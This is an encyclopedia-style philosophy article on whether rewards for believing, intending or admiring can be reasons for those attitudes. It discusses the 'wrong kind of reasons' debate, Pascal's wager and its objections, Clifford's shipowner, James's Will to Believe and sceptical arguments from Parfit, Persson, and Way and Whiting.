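# Rewards for mental states: Pascal's wager, demons, and the wrong kind of reasons

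## What it means to be rewarded for a state of mind

Most incentives depend on what people do, but a few depend only on what they believe, want, intend or admire. Philosophers disagree about whether such an incentive can be a reason for the state of mind itself, or only a reason to want to be in that state or to take steps to get into it. A precursor of this dispute is Blaise Pascal's argument that the expected rewards of believing in God make belief reasonable. Since the early 2000s, philosophers have mostly discussed the dispute under the name "the wrong kind of reason".

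### A hand and a belief

Suppose a demon offers you a thousand pounds to raise your right hand. You want the money, so the offer is plainly a reason to raise your hand. Now suppose a second demon, who can read minds, offers you the same sum to believe that the number of stars is even. You have no evidence either way. Saying that you believe it, betting on it or acting as though it were true won't earn the money, because this demon pays only for the belief itself. The money is worth as much as before, but it is hard to know how to respond to the offer.

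In *Why is Belief Involuntary?*, Bennett says that an offer induces you *immediately* to do something if you respond by doing it "just like that", without first doing something else as a means to it. Raising your hand for money meets this condition. You have to notice the offer and form an intention, but these are parts of responding to it, not steps you take to raise your hand. Neurons also fire, but you don't think about them. Belief seems not to work like this. Bribes and threats can change beliefs, but Bennett sets aside two ways they do so as uninteresting. A threat can supply evidence. If you think someone is incapable of making threats, and that person threatens to kick you unless you change your mind, you will change it, but you would also have changed it if you had overheard them threaten a stranger. A bribe can also get you to do something that later produces the belief, such as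 keeping pious company or visiting a hypnotist.

With both of those routes closed, Bennett finds the idea of believing for a bribe close to absurd, and suspects that something deeper than the limits of human psychology rules it out, though he admits that he fails to identify it. He uses "belief" to mean regarding a claim as highly likely. Affirming a claim in one's heart, or throwing one's weight behind it, is instead an intellectual act, and Bennett thinks that philosophers who call belief voluntary have usually had some such act in mind.

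Even if nobody could believe for money, the money might still be a reason to believe. The puzzle arises partly because the offer raises two questions that are easy to confuse, whether the number of stars is even and whether it would be good to believe that it is. Hieronymi (2013), in *The Use of Reasons in Thought*, separates them, and the money bears only on the second. When you are offered money to raise your hand, there is only one question, whether to raise it. Anything that counts in favour of raising your hand bears on that question, so the money helps to answer it.

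### Attitudes, reasons and fit

Philosophers use the word *attitude* for a mental state that is about something, which they call its *object*. A belief is about a way the world might be, an intention is about something to be done, and admiration is about a person or a thing. Hunger is not an attitude in this sense. You might have a reason to make yourself hungry before a feast, but it would be odd for someone to ask your reasons for being hungry, as they might ask your reasons for believing something.

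A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of a response, whether or not anyone responds to it. A *motivating reason* is a consideration on the basis of which someone actually acts or believes something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates the difference with a tax on sugary drinks. The tax would help to reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for a government to introduce it. But the government may introduce it because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks, and then the shares are at least part of its motivating reason. A motivating reason can also be false. Othello kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never happened, so he has a motivating reason to kill her but no normative reason.

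Normative reasons can also be outweighed. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone may be a stronger reason not to. So calling the demon's thousand pounds a normative reason to believe something means only that the money counts in favour of believing it, not that you ought to believe it, all things considered. This claim is fairly modest, but its opponents deny that the money counts in favour of the belief at all.

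Reasons for attitudes seem to come in two kinds. An *object-given reason* comes from facts about what the attitude is about, and a *state-given reason* comes from facts about being in the state. Hieronymi traces the labels to Derek Parfit and Christian Piller. In a passage that Lee (2024) quotes, Parfit describes state-given reasons for a belief as given by facts that would make having the belief good in some way. Both kinds can favour the same belief, as an example in Sharadin's *Schroeder on the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem for Attitudes* shows. The belief is that the next card from a well-shuffled pack of 52 will be a spade. If you learn that the next card is black, the chance of a spade rises from one in four to one in two. If you learn instead that terrorists will torture your family unless you believe the card will be a spade, that seems to favour the belief far more strongly, even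 though the chance of a spade is still one in four.

An attitude is *fitting* when it gets its object right, to paraphrase McHugh's *Attitudes and the Normativity of Fittingness*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* also describes a fitting attitude as one that its object merits or is worthy of. Admiration is fitting when its object is admirable, fear when its object is dangerous, and amusement when its object is funny. The standard for each attitude comes from the kind of attitude it is. Amusement at a cruel joke may be morally wrong, but it is still fitting if the joke is funny. Usefulness doesn't make an attitude fitting either. A demon who threatens torture out of vanity is clearly an unfitting object of admiration, as Hooker (2024) remarks, however much pain the admiration would spare us.

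The table gives an example of each term for a belief, an intention and an attitude of admiration.

| | Belief that it will rain tonight | Intention to go to the cinema tomorrow | Admiration for a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normative reason | The barometer is falling | The film will be fun | The neighbour is generous |
| Motivating reason (here a bad one) | Your horoscope predicted a wet evening | You think a friend will be there, who is in fact abroad | You credit the neighbour with a rescue that someone else carried out |
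| Object-given reason | Dark clouds are coming in from the west | Tickets are half price | The neighbour tells the truth when it is costly |
| State-given reason | A demon will pay you for believing it | A demon will pay you tonight for intending to go, whether or not you go | A demon will hurt you unless you admire the neighbour |
| The attitude is fitting if | It will rain | Going is worth choosing | The neighbour is admirable |

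Two entries in the bottom row are open to dispute. Many philosophers hold that a belief meets its standard if and only if it is true, but Gertken and Kiesewetter, in *The right and the wrong kind of reasons*, doubt that all and only true claims are worthy of belief. There is no settled view of the standard for intentions, and "worth choosing" is only a plausible candidate.

A consideration is *of the wrong kind* when it seems to favour an attitude without bearing on whether the attitude is fitting. The phrase comes from Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *The Strike of the Demon* (2004), and it first named a difficulty for the theory that for a thing to be valuable just is for there to be reasons to value it. If a demon will kill you unless you value a cup of mud, you seem to have an excellent reason to value the mud, but the mud is still worthless. Such reasons were "wrong" because they were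 no use to the theory. Philosophers now also apply the label to reasons for beliefs and intentions, where no theory of value need be at stake, and it does not imply that the reasons are bad. Suppose you believe that today will go well because you are a Capricorn. Hieronymi points out that this is a poor reason, but one of the right kind, because you take it to show that the belief is true. The fact that you would feel better if you believed it is a reason of the wrong kind, but it is not a bad consideration in favour of having the belief.

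### Three marks of the suspect reasons

Mark Schroeder's *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* (2012) suggests a way to recognise such reasons without first settling what they are. It starts from two arguments for believing in God. Anselm offered what he took to be evidence that God exists, while Pascal pointed to the benefits of believing and the drawbacks of not believing. Schroeder identifies several differences between these arguments, then finds much the same differences elsewhere.

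*Reasons of the wrong kind are hard or impossible to respond to directly.* If Anselm's argument convinces you, you believe in God, but if Pascal's does, you can take the Eucharist more often, talk less theology with your atheist friends, and hope that belief follows. Some philosophers say that believing directly for Pascal's reasons is impossible. Schroeder needs only the weaker claim that it is much harder than believing for reasons like Anselm's.

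*Rewards for an attitude leave at least one central dimension of its rationality untouched.* Knowing about the demon's money does not make it any more rational, as a matter of belief, to think that the number of stars is even, and someone who came to believe it for the money would not be believing rationally. Schroeder leaves open whether the belief would be rational in some broader sense because it pays.

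*They do not affect whether the attitude is fitting.* The number of stars is what it is, whatever the demon pays.

The same pattern appears for admiration and for intentions. In the toxin puzzle, a billionaire pays you for intending to drink something unpleasant, whether or not you drink it. The mark of fit is harder to apply there because philosophers disagree about what makes an intention fitting. None of the marks is present when a demon rewards you for raising your hand. Schroeder also lists a fourth mark, a recognisable "flavour" that the suspect reasons share. This is hard to test, and Hieronymi suspects that the distinction has relied mostly on an intuitive sense of the difference all along.

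These marks are typical signs rather than a definition. Gertken and Kiesewetter compare them to the inference that an animal can fly because it is a bird, which is usually safe but sometimes wrong. A reason can have one mark without the other, most visibly when it is a reason for action. If a demon threatens to torture you unless you make an incorrect chess move, the threat does not make the move correct, but you can easily act on it. Conversely, a surprise party waiting for you at home may be a reason to go home, but you could never act on it, since finding out about the party would spoil it. Difficulty in responding to a reason is also very common. Hieronymi observes that people typically find it harder to do something because it is their duty than because it is fun, and nobody concludes that duty is the wrong kind of reason.

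Hieronymi also makes a point about method. An inquiry starts from signs, but a good account of what underlies them may show that some cases with those signs were never instances of the thing being studied. A case therefore cannot refute an account merely by having the signs. This seems right, but the signs still matter. The mind-reading demon's offer has all three, and any account that failed to distinguish it from ordinary evidence would not have explained what it set out to explain.

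### The two positions and where they part

*Scepticism about wrong-kind reasons* is the view that a reward for an attitude is a reason only to want the attitude or bring it about, never a reason for the attitude itself. The opposing view is that such a reward can be a reason for the attitude itself. When applied to belief, the sceptical view is called *evidentialism*, because it leaves evidence as the only source of reasons to believe, and the opposing view is called *pragmatism*. In *Reasons and Belief*, Fogal describes pragmatists as holding that practical considerations can affect what we ought to believe by being reasons for or against belief that are not evidence. In *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, Leary (2021) frames the issue as whether such considerations can be *genuinely normative* reasons of the wrong kind, so the fact that people call them reasons does not settle it.

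The sides agree about more than this suggests. Imagine that an angel offers you a harmless pill that will make you believe that the number of stars is even. With the demon's thousand pounds on offer, a sceptic and a pragmatist can both tell you to swallow it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pragmatic Arguments and Belief in God* distinguishes having reason to think a claim true from having reason to induce belief in it, and both sides rely on this distinction. Their disagreement is still more than verbal, because they give different answers to further questions on which a good deal else depends.

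One problem is where to draw the line between the right and wrong kinds of reason. The obvious proposal, that object-given reasons are of the right kind and state-given reasons of the wrong kind, has trouble with a demon who demands admiration for itself. The demon's threat is a fact about the thing you are to admire, so the proposal seems to count it as a reason of the right kind. Schroeder rejects the proposal on other grounds. Sceptics face the problem too, since, as Gertken and Kiesewetter note, they still have to explain why some considerations are reasons for an attitude while others, easily mistaken for them, are reasons for something else.

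The pill is useful to you only as a means to the belief. This may suggest that you have reason to take it only because you have reason to hold the belief. A sceptic has to reject that inference, and will say that the money directly gives you a reason to get yourself to believe.

The sides may also disagree about whether states of mind can be assessed as choices. Someone could treat believing that the number is even, believing that it is odd, and suspending judgement as three options, assign each a payoff, and recommend the best, just as they would with raising or not raising a hand. It is less clear whether this is a legitimate way to evaluate a belief or only a way to evaluate the act of acquiring one.

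Finally, Bennett's difficulty is that nobody seems able to respond to such rewards directly. How much this matters depends on a principle that Gertken and Kiesewetter take from Joseph Raz, that a fact is a reason for a response only if people can respond in that way for that reason. If the principle is true, an inability to believe for money would show that money is no reason to believe, but otherwise the inability might just be a limitation of ours. The surprise party example is some evidence that there are reasons nobody can act on.

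## Pascal's wager and the duty to follow evidence

Pascal's wager comes from one of the notes for a defence of Christianity that Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician and religious writer, left when he died in 1662. His editors published the notes as the *Pensées*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* quotes Ian Hacking's description of two pieces of paper with handwriting going in all directions, full of erasures and afterthoughts, so anyone who sets out the argument has to tidy it up. Whereas Anselm had tried to prove that God exists, Pascal thinks that reason can't settle the question and argues that you should bet on God anyway because of what you could win. The wager resembles the mind-reading demon's offer, with a much larger prize, but it is less clear whether the prize is for believing something or for doing something.

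### Two arguments for the same bet

Pascal imagines an opponent who says it is right not to bet at all. He answers that you are already in the game, so declining to bet on God amounts to betting against. He then describes the stakes, in John Warrington's translation, which the University of York's *LaTeX source for Pascal's Wager* reproduces: "if you win, you win all; if you lose, you lose nothing". There are four outcomes, since you can bet for or against God and God either exists or does not.

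| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | You gain everything | Nothing changes |
| Wager against God | Misery | Nothing changes |

Wagering for God can't turn out worse than wagering against, and it turns out better if God exists. This *dominance* argument needs no estimate of how likely God is, so it suits someone who thinks reason can't help answer the question. But it gives no reason to wager for God to someone who is certain that there is no God, because that person cares only about the right-hand column, where the outcomes are equal.

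Pascal's dominance argument fails if believers are any worse off than nonbelievers when God does not exist, and they may be. Pascal's imagined opponent immediately objects that he may be wagering too much. If there is no God, a believer has given up some worldly pleasures for nothing and has a false belief, and Pascal himself lists error among the things we naturally shun.

Pascal's second argument allows for these drawbacks. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Pascal starts with a game in which you stake one life on the toss of a fair coin. If the prize is two lives, you gain one or lose one, so the expected value is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0, and you might as well play. If the prize is three lives, the expected value is ½ × 2 + ½ × (−1) = ½, and you would be foolish not to play. He then replaces the prize with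 an infinitely happy life that never ends. In modern notation, *p* is the probability that God exists and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite values.

| | God exists (probability *p*) | God does not exist (probability 1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | *p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × f₁ = ∞ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | *p* × f₂ + (1 − *p*) × f₃, which is finite |

A religious life may require great sacrifice, so that f₁ is far below f₃, but no finite sacrifice changes the infinite expected value of the top row. The expected value of wagering for God is still infinite even if *p* is one in a million. You can avoid this conclusion only if *p* is zero or smaller than every ordinary positive number.

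This requires stronger assumptions. You must assign some positive probability to God's existence, you must be rationally required to maximise expected value, and it must be possible for a prize to have infinite value. Standard versions of decision theory rule out infinite value, because they assume that if you prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to you as B. Hájek and Jackson point out in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* that if salvation has infinite value, no gamble between salvation and nothing is exactly as good as one dollar, since any chance of salvation, however small, is better than the dollar, and having no chance is worse.

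### Advice for someone who cannot believe

The opponent eventually accepts the argument but complains, "I am so made that I cannot believe." Pascal agrees that this is a difficulty, but he blames it on the passions rather than a lack of proofs. Instead of offering more proofs, he advises the opponent to do what others once in the same position did and act as though he already believed, taking holy water and having masses said. Pascal says this will naturally bring him to believe and will also dull his cleverness or, in a literal translation of the French, make him a beast. When the opponent says he is afraid of exactly this, Pascal asks what he has to lose.

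So Pascal recommends a course of action that ends in belief, and does not expect anyone to believe for the prize "just like that", as Bennett would put it. Bennett sets such routes aside, but they matter to what the prize gives you reason to do. Suppose that God rewards only believers, and that going to Mass gives you some probability *q* of coming to believe. The expected value of going to Mass is then *q* times an infinite amount, plus something finite, which is infinite. This result assumes only that you have reason to do things that may get you the prize, not that the prize is a reason for the belief.

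A sceptic about wrong-kind reasons can therefore accept everything in the wager up to this point and go to Mass, just as a sceptic could swallow the angel's pill. Some readers take Pascal to conclude that you ought to believe in God, but that conclusion requires a further step from a reason to cause a belief to a reason for the belief. His advice to the opponent doesn't supply that step. Gertken and Kiesewetter use the wager as their classic example of a reason for belief that isn't evidence, but they claim only that if the expected value is a reason for belief, it is a reason of this kind.

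What God would reward is also uncertain. Hájek and Jackson distinguish wagering by believing in God from wagering by acting as if God exists or making a religious commitment. A follower of Pascal might say that God will reward anyone who sincerely tries to believe, even if they fail. The prize would then be for something people can do, like the thousand pounds for raising a hand, and the puzzle about rewards for belief wouldn't arise. In *A Permissivist Defense of Pascal's Wager*, Jackson (2021) thinks belief alone is probably not enough for salvation, since in the Christian tradition demons believe in God and are not saved. But she allows that belief may be necessary, in which case part of what God rewards is still a state of mind.

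### Coin tosses and rival gods

The reasoning that recommends going to Mass also recommends a good deal else. Antony Duff noticed this in 1986 and Alan Hájek developed it in 2003. Suppose that you toss a fair coin, intending to wager for God if it lands heads and against if it lands tails. Before the toss, your expected value is

½ × ∞ + ½ × (a finite amount) = ∞.

If you wagered for God only if your ticket won a lottery with a million tickets, the expected value would still be infinite, the same as if you simply wagered for God. Hájek adds that if you ignore the wager and go out for a hamburger, there is some small chance that you will end up believing in God anyway. The same is true if you try as hard as you can to avoid belief, because you might fail. Almost everything you could do therefore has the same infinite expected value, so maximising expected value doesn't require you to wager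 for God, and Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if all his premises are true.

The natural reply is that a better chance of an infinite prize is worth more than a worse one. Jackson and Rogers give this reply in *Salvaging Pascal’s Wager*, and regard the coin toss as a formal rather than a substantive problem for the wager. In an example of theirs that Hájek and Jackson discuss, you choose between a 0.9 chance and a 0.1 chance of infinite value. Ordinary arithmetic with ∞ makes these equal, but you should obviously take the 0.9. This looks right, and it suggests that ∞ represents the prize poorly. Some other infinite numbers do shrink when you halve them.

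Hájek agrees that such numbers can make the argument valid, but worries that they don't fit Pascal's theology. Pascal writes that adding one to infinity adds nothing, which fits the idea that salvation is the best thing possible. An infinite number that shrinks when you halve it will usually also grow when you add to it, and then something could be better than salvation. Jackson and Rogers would rather give up the claim that nothing could be better. This seems a small loss for anyone more interested in the argument than in Pascal's own beliefs.

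Bradley Monton instead replies that if the coin lands tails, you are back where you started, and whatever made it reasonable to toss the coin makes it reasonable to toss it again. If you keep tossing, then with probability 1 you will end up wagering for God. Steven Robertson answered that this depends on the gamble. If you roll a four-sided die, then a nine-sided one, then a sixteen-sided one and so on, and wager for God only when a die lands on one chosen face, the chance that you ever do so is a half. Monton and Kenny Easwaran restored the result by imagining uncountably many rolls, which they admit nobody could carry out.

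The wager can also use a finite prize. Suppose *p* is the probability that God exists, and that by wagering for God you gain G if God exists and lose C if not. You should wager when *p* × G is greater than (1 − *p*) × C. If *p* is one in a thousand, the gain has to be more than 999 times the loss. When this condition holds, tossing a coin to decide is worse than wagering outright, so the two no longer tie. Hájek and Jackson note that a finite prize could still persuade everyone who gives God's existence a positive probability. Pascal's readers are finite in number, so one of them has the smallest positive probability, and the prize need only be large enough for that person.

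Very large finite prizes also cause problems. In Nick Bostrom's version of "Pascal's mugging", an unarmed mugger promises Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger will keep the promise. The expected return is therefore 100 happy days, so he hands over the wallet. Many philosophers conclude that we may ignore such tiny probabilities, but it is hard to say which ones without creating new paradoxes. Others think that handing over the wallet is less bad than those paradoxes.

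The best-known objection to the wager is that there are many possible gods to wager on. Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. Pascal's second column, "God does not exist", covers every possibility except the Catholic God, including other gods who promise infinite rewards to their own followers. Such gods are easy to invent. James Cargile imagined a different god for every real number, each of whom likes contemplating that number above all else. There might also be a god who punishes those who wager on him and rewards those who don't. If some rival god would punish you infinitely for wagering on Pascal's God, the expected value of that wager includes ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

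Defenders reply that some gods are more probable than others, and that you should bet on the most probable when the prizes are equal. George Schlesinger and William Lycan argue that an absolutely perfect God is the simplest hypothesis and therefore the most likely, and Jeff Jordan would dismiss gods with no tradition behind them. Paul Saka, in remarks on a University of Houston page, objects that we can't rule out a possibility just because someone made it up, and that Buddhism and other sincerely held religions would still defeat the argument. Duncan concludes that the usual, ambitious form of the many-gods objection fails but that a more modest one defeats the standard wager.

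Ranking the gods by probability helps with both the coin-toss and rival-gods objections. But it makes the wager depend on the kind of judgement that Pascal said we could not make by reason. Someone who thinks the evidence can show that one God is more likely than another has less need of an argument that works no matter how weak the evidence is.

None of these difficulties affects the demon's offer of a thousand pounds, because the sum is finite and the demon's existence is not in doubt. Even if the wager failed completely, the question would remain whether a reward can be a reason to believe.

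### Clifford's shipowner

The English mathematician W. K. Clifford thought that believing for such a reason was morally wrong. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), he describes a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The ship is old, was not very well built, and has often needed repairs. The owner has doubts about it and thinks that perhaps he should pay to have it overhauled. Instead he talks himself out of his doubts by telling himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, and that Providence will surely look after the families on board. He becomes sincerely convinced that it is safe and watches it leave without worry. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

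Clifford holds the shipowner responsible for the deaths, however sincere he was, because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had. Clifford thinks he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. He concludes that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

The shipowner follows something close to Pascal's advice. He directs his thoughts until belief comes, rather than deciding to believe, and he has a financial motive. Clifford blames him for the belief itself, because no belief is wholly separate from action and each unsupported belief makes us and the people around us more credulous. This is Clifford's reply to the objection that the shipowner's real offence was sending out an unsafe ship, which he could have inspected whatever he believed.

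That reply makes Clifford a less straightforward ally of evidentialism than he first appears. The harm that credulity does to society is a bad effect of holding beliefs in a certain way, not evidence about whether a ship is sound, so it looks more like a state-given reason against those beliefs. If harms of this kind can be reasons against a belief, it is hard to see why benefits could not be reasons for one. A sceptic would have to say that Clifford has given us reasons to avoid becoming credulous, and that whether his shipowner had reason to *believe* the ship was safe is a separate question.

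### James's exception

William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, replied to Clifford in *The Will to Believe* (1896), reprinted in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 2*. He calls a choice between two hypotheses an *option*, and he calls an option *genuine* if it meets three conditions.

- It is *live* if both hypotheses strike the person choosing as real possibilities. An invitation to become either a theosophist or a Muslim would not, James supposes, be live for his audience.
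- It is *forced* if there is no way to avoid choosing. "Take your umbrella or leave it behind" is not forced, because you could stay at home, but "accept this truth or go without it" is.
- It is *momentous* if the opportunity is unique, much is at stake and the decision is hard to reverse. A chemist who spends a year on a hypothesis that comes to nothing has lost only time, so that option is trivial.

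James's thesis is that our "passional nature", meaning our hopes, fears and other feelings, may and must decide a genuine option that "cannot by its nature be decided on intellectual grounds". Clifford says we should suspend judgement in such a case. James answers that suspending judgement is itself a decision of the passions and carries the same risk of missing the truth. We want to believe truths and avoid errors, and these aims can conflict. Someone who never believes without sufficient evidence is guided more by the fear of error than by the desire for truth, and no evidence shows that this is the better policy.

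James's thesis permits much less than Pascal's argument. The expected-value argument applies to anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability, even if their evidence counts overwhelmingly against it. James's thesis does not apply to such a person, because the evidence has decided the matter. It also does not excuse the shipowner, who could have had his ship inspected. James thinks that Pascal's offer is not live for people with no prior tendency to believe in masses and holy water. Someone claiming to be the Mahdi, a redeemer whom many Muslims expect, could promise us infinite happiness by the same logic, and we would be unmoved. But James calls Pascal's argument "a regular clincher" for someone already inclined to believe.

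The demon's offer is an awkward case for James. No evidence settles whether the number of stars is even, and you lose the money if you suspend judgement, just as you would if you believed the number was odd. But few people are inclined to believe either answer, so the option is hardly live.

The requirement that the option be forced causes the most trouble. Pascal and James are right that you can't put off deciding how to live, and that you go without religion while you're undecided. But this doesn't rule out suspending *belief*, since an agnostic can pray and go to church in the hope that God exists. Unless the benefits depend on belief itself, James has shown only that we must choose between ways of life, and a Cliffordian can make that choice without believing anything beyond the evidence.

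### Jackson's defence

Jackson combines Pascal's prize with something like James's restriction. She considers two objections to the wager. The first is that nobody can believe in God for the sake of the prize. Defenders have often responded by making the wager about action, as Pascal arguably did. The second is that a belief acquired this way would be irrational. Defenders have often granted that it would be irrational on the evidence but said it is worth having anyway. Jackson thinks both replies concede too much.

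Jackson's alternative relies on *permissivism*, the view that a body of evidence can make more than one attitude to a claim rational. A juror with inconclusive evidence might be rational either to believe that the defendant is guilty or to suspend judgement. Jackson argues that if permissivism is true of a single person's evidence, it is probably true of many people's evidence about God. There are serious arguments on both sides, and informed people disagree. She doesn't argue for permissivism itself.

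If your evidence permits you either to believe in God or to suspend judgement, the prize can break the tie. Jackson sees no ground for calling the resulting belief irrational, because the evidence already allowed it. She also thinks we have more control over our beliefs in such cases. Philosophers who deny that we can believe at will tend to use examples like a bribe to believe that 2 + 2 = 5, where the evidence is all on one side. It is easier to imagine someone torn between two views settling on one. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen recalls a period before his conversion when he could switch at will between seeing the universe as self-sufficient and seeing it as dependent on something else, much as one can see the same drawing as a duck or a rabbit.

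The defence leaves out anyone whose evidence rules out belief in God, although Pascal's calculation included everyone with a positive *p*. An opponent can also deny that evidence is ever permissive, or say that a belief held for the sake of a prize is badly held even if the evidence allows it. Jackson replies to the second objection that the belief would still have enough evidence behind it, whatever the believer's motive.

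A sceptic about wrong-kind reasons can also use Jackson's distinction between direct control, in which someone simply believes, and "semi-direct" control, in which they deliberate for a while or concentrate on the evidence for one side. Semi-direct control is easier to believe in, but deliberating and concentrating are actions. If the prize leads someone to believe through these actions, the sceptic can say that the prize was a reason for the actions, as it was for taking holy water, and that the evidence was the only reason for the belief. To rule this out, Jackson needs cases of direct control, and she accepts that she is unlikely to persuade convinced opponents that there are any.

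## The view that a reward is a reason only to want or cause the attitude

Sceptics about wrong-kind reasons can follow Pascal's advice because they take the reward to be a reason to want or cause belief, not a reason to believe. Allan Gibbard drew the underlying distinction for emotions in 1990. If your employer humiliates you, it may make sense to be angry and also to want not to be, because you might lose your job if you are. That risk gives you a reason to want to be calm, but it doesn't make the humiliation any less outrageous. John Skorupski sorts reasons into reasons for belief, for action and for feeling, and treats the benefits of having a feeling as reasons for action.

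Philosophers use "evidentialism" for several views. Kelly's *Varieties of Evidentialism* (2025) separates the rejection of pragmatism from the ideas that evidence determines which beliefs are justified and that epistemology should put evidence first. You could accept that only evidence justifies a belief and still think that a reward is a reason to hold an unjustified one. So sceptics can't make their case just by showing that beliefs held for money are unjustified.

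### A reason for a different attitude

Derek Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), uses desires to explain object-given and state-given reasons. He divides each kind in two, because something can be good in itself or for its effects. If a friend is in pain, you might have reasons of all four kinds to want the pain to end.

| | Good in itself | Good for its effects |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given reasons | The end of the pain would be good | Your friend could enjoy life again |
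| State-given reasons | Your wanting it to end may be good | Your sympathy would comfort your friend |

Parfit thinks that the reasons in the bottom row are better regarded as reasons to want to have the desire, and to try to have it. You could want to have your sympathy, which would then be the object of a second desire. The comfort it would bring is a fact about that object, and so an object-given reason for the second desire. Similarly, the demon's thousand pounds is an object-given reason to want to believe that the number of stars is even. The money is worth just as much on this view, but it counts in favour of wanting the belief rather than of the belief itself.

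Parfit also imagines knowing that someone will torture him tomorrow. He might be better off wanting this to happen, since he would then look forward to it happily. The desire would still be irrational, because it is irrational to want torture for its own sake. But it might be rational for him to cause himself to have the desire, which he calls a case of "rational irrationality". He thinks that philosophers who count desires as rational when they have good effects have confused having a rational desire with being rational in causing oneself to have it. In Appendix A of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit was again sceptical of state-given reasons.

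If Parfit is right, we need to explain why the money seems so obviously to be a reason to believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem*, sceptics usually answer that people confuse reasons to desire something with reasons to get themselves to desire it, and say much the same about belief. The view also helps the theory that explains value in terms of reasons. As Gertken and Kiesewetter note, the demon's threat is no longer a problem for that theory if the threat is only a reason to want to value the cup of mud.

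Redescribing the reward as a reason to want the belief does not refute the opposing view, because an opponent can agree and add that the money is also a reason for the belief. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say this about desires and other favourable attitudes. In *Primary and Secondary Reasons* (2007), Ingmar Persson gives the name "downward claim" to their view that any reason to want to have such an attitude is also a reason for the attitude itself. He points out that nothing similar is true of beliefs about beliefs. The fact that you always walk around ladders may be a reason to believe that you believe ladders are unlucky, but it is no reason to believe that ladders are unlucky.

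In another of Persson's cases, the demon will hurt you unless, on Friday of next week, you desire a saucer of mud. You now have a reason to want to have that desire on Friday. By the downward claim, you also now have a reason for the desire itself, but it is hard to see what that could mean, since desiring mud today would not help and you may have forgotten the threat by Friday. This case seems less damaging than Persson suggests, because actions raise the same puzzle. You can have a reason now to telephone someone next Friday, even though you may have forgotten it by then.

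### Reasons and what we can respond to

The best-known argument for scepticism applies Raz's principle to the demon's offer.

1. A fact is a reason for you to respond in some way only if you are able to respond in that way for that reason.
2. You are not able to believe that the number of stars is even for the reason that you would earn a thousand pounds.
3. So the fact that you would earn a thousand pounds is not a reason for you to believe it.

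The first premise goes further than the idea that you can't have a reason to do the impossible. You could easily believe that the number of stars is even if an astronomer you trusted told you so, but you can't believe it for the money. Jonathan Way and Daniel Whiting's *Reasons and Guidance* (2016) defends the premise as a way to capture the idea that reasons must be able to guide us. If the soil is dry, it would be good if Lilian turned on the sprinkler, and just as good if it rained, but only Lilian has a reason to water the garden. Similarly, Jessica may be about to grow taller, and it would be good if she did, since she could then join the basketball team. But the team is not a reason for her to grow, because she can't grow for a reason. A sceptic likewise thinks that, given the demon's money, it would be good if you had the belief, but that it doesn't follow that you have a reason to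 believe.

Persson's account of a *direct response* supports the second premise. You respond directly to a reason when your attitude is the immediate conclusion of reasoning you accept. If you think that nature shows signs of design, and that God exists if it does, you can conclude that God exists. If you think instead that you will gain eternal bliss if and only if you believe in God, the attitude you can reach directly is a desire to believe in God. Persson adds that this would still be true if we could believe at will. The belief would then result from our wanting it, so the bliss would still first be a reason to want to believe.

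If Persson is right, the obstacle to believing for a reward is more than a human limitation. But a desire that comes between a reason and a response does not obviously make the response indirect. When you raise your hand for money, you also want the money and form an intention, and Bennett treats that desire and intention as parts of responding to the offer. Persson needs a further argument for treating the desire to believe differently.

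#### Surprise parties and ice cream

Schroeder's surprise party is the standard counterexample to the first premise. In Way and Whiting's version, Beth loves surprise parties, and one will start at her house at five. A friend who knows about the party could tell her, "I can't tell you what it is, but there's a reason for you to go home." This sounds true, even though Beth could never go home for that reason.

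Schroeder's other example does not depend on ignorance. Joel's family, his friends, his wife's career and his love of surfing all tie him to Los Angeles. He also loves an ice cream that he can get only in Madison, Wisconsin, which gives him a very weak reason to move there. Given how much he cares about what ties him to Los Angeles, he is incapable of moving for the ice cream.

Some sceptics deny that Beth has a reason to go home, because she can't respond to it. They can say that it would be good if she went home, just as it would be good if it rained on Lilian's garden. This is consistent, but it means that the friend's remark is false, which is hard to accept. Others weaken the principle and require only that a reason be able to move you to some extent. That may help with Joel's case, though Schroeder says Joel isn't tempted even slightly. It doesn't help with Beth's. As Way and Whiting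 point out, the weaker principle may also let rewards count as reasons for attitudes again, since someone might feel a slight pull towards a belief that would be good for them.

Way and Whiting prefer to distinguish a general ability from an ability to do something here and now. Without a racket, the tennis player Andy Murray can't serve here and now, but he still has a general ability to serve. They argue that a reason for a response requires only a general ability to make that type of response for that type of reason. Joel can do things for the sake of ice cream, such as visiting an ice cream parlour, even though his other concerns stop him moving to Madison for it. Beth can take the number 10 bus because it goes to the bowling alley, and she would be reasoning in the same way if she went home because there was a party there. So neither example refutes this version of the principle.

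It still seems to rule out rewards for belief. Way and Whiting adapt a case from Roderick Firth in which Jane Doe is seriously ill and is more likely to survive if she believes she will. Unlike Beth, Jane has no general ability to believe things for the benefits of believing them, so nothing is interfering with an ability she exercises on other occasions.

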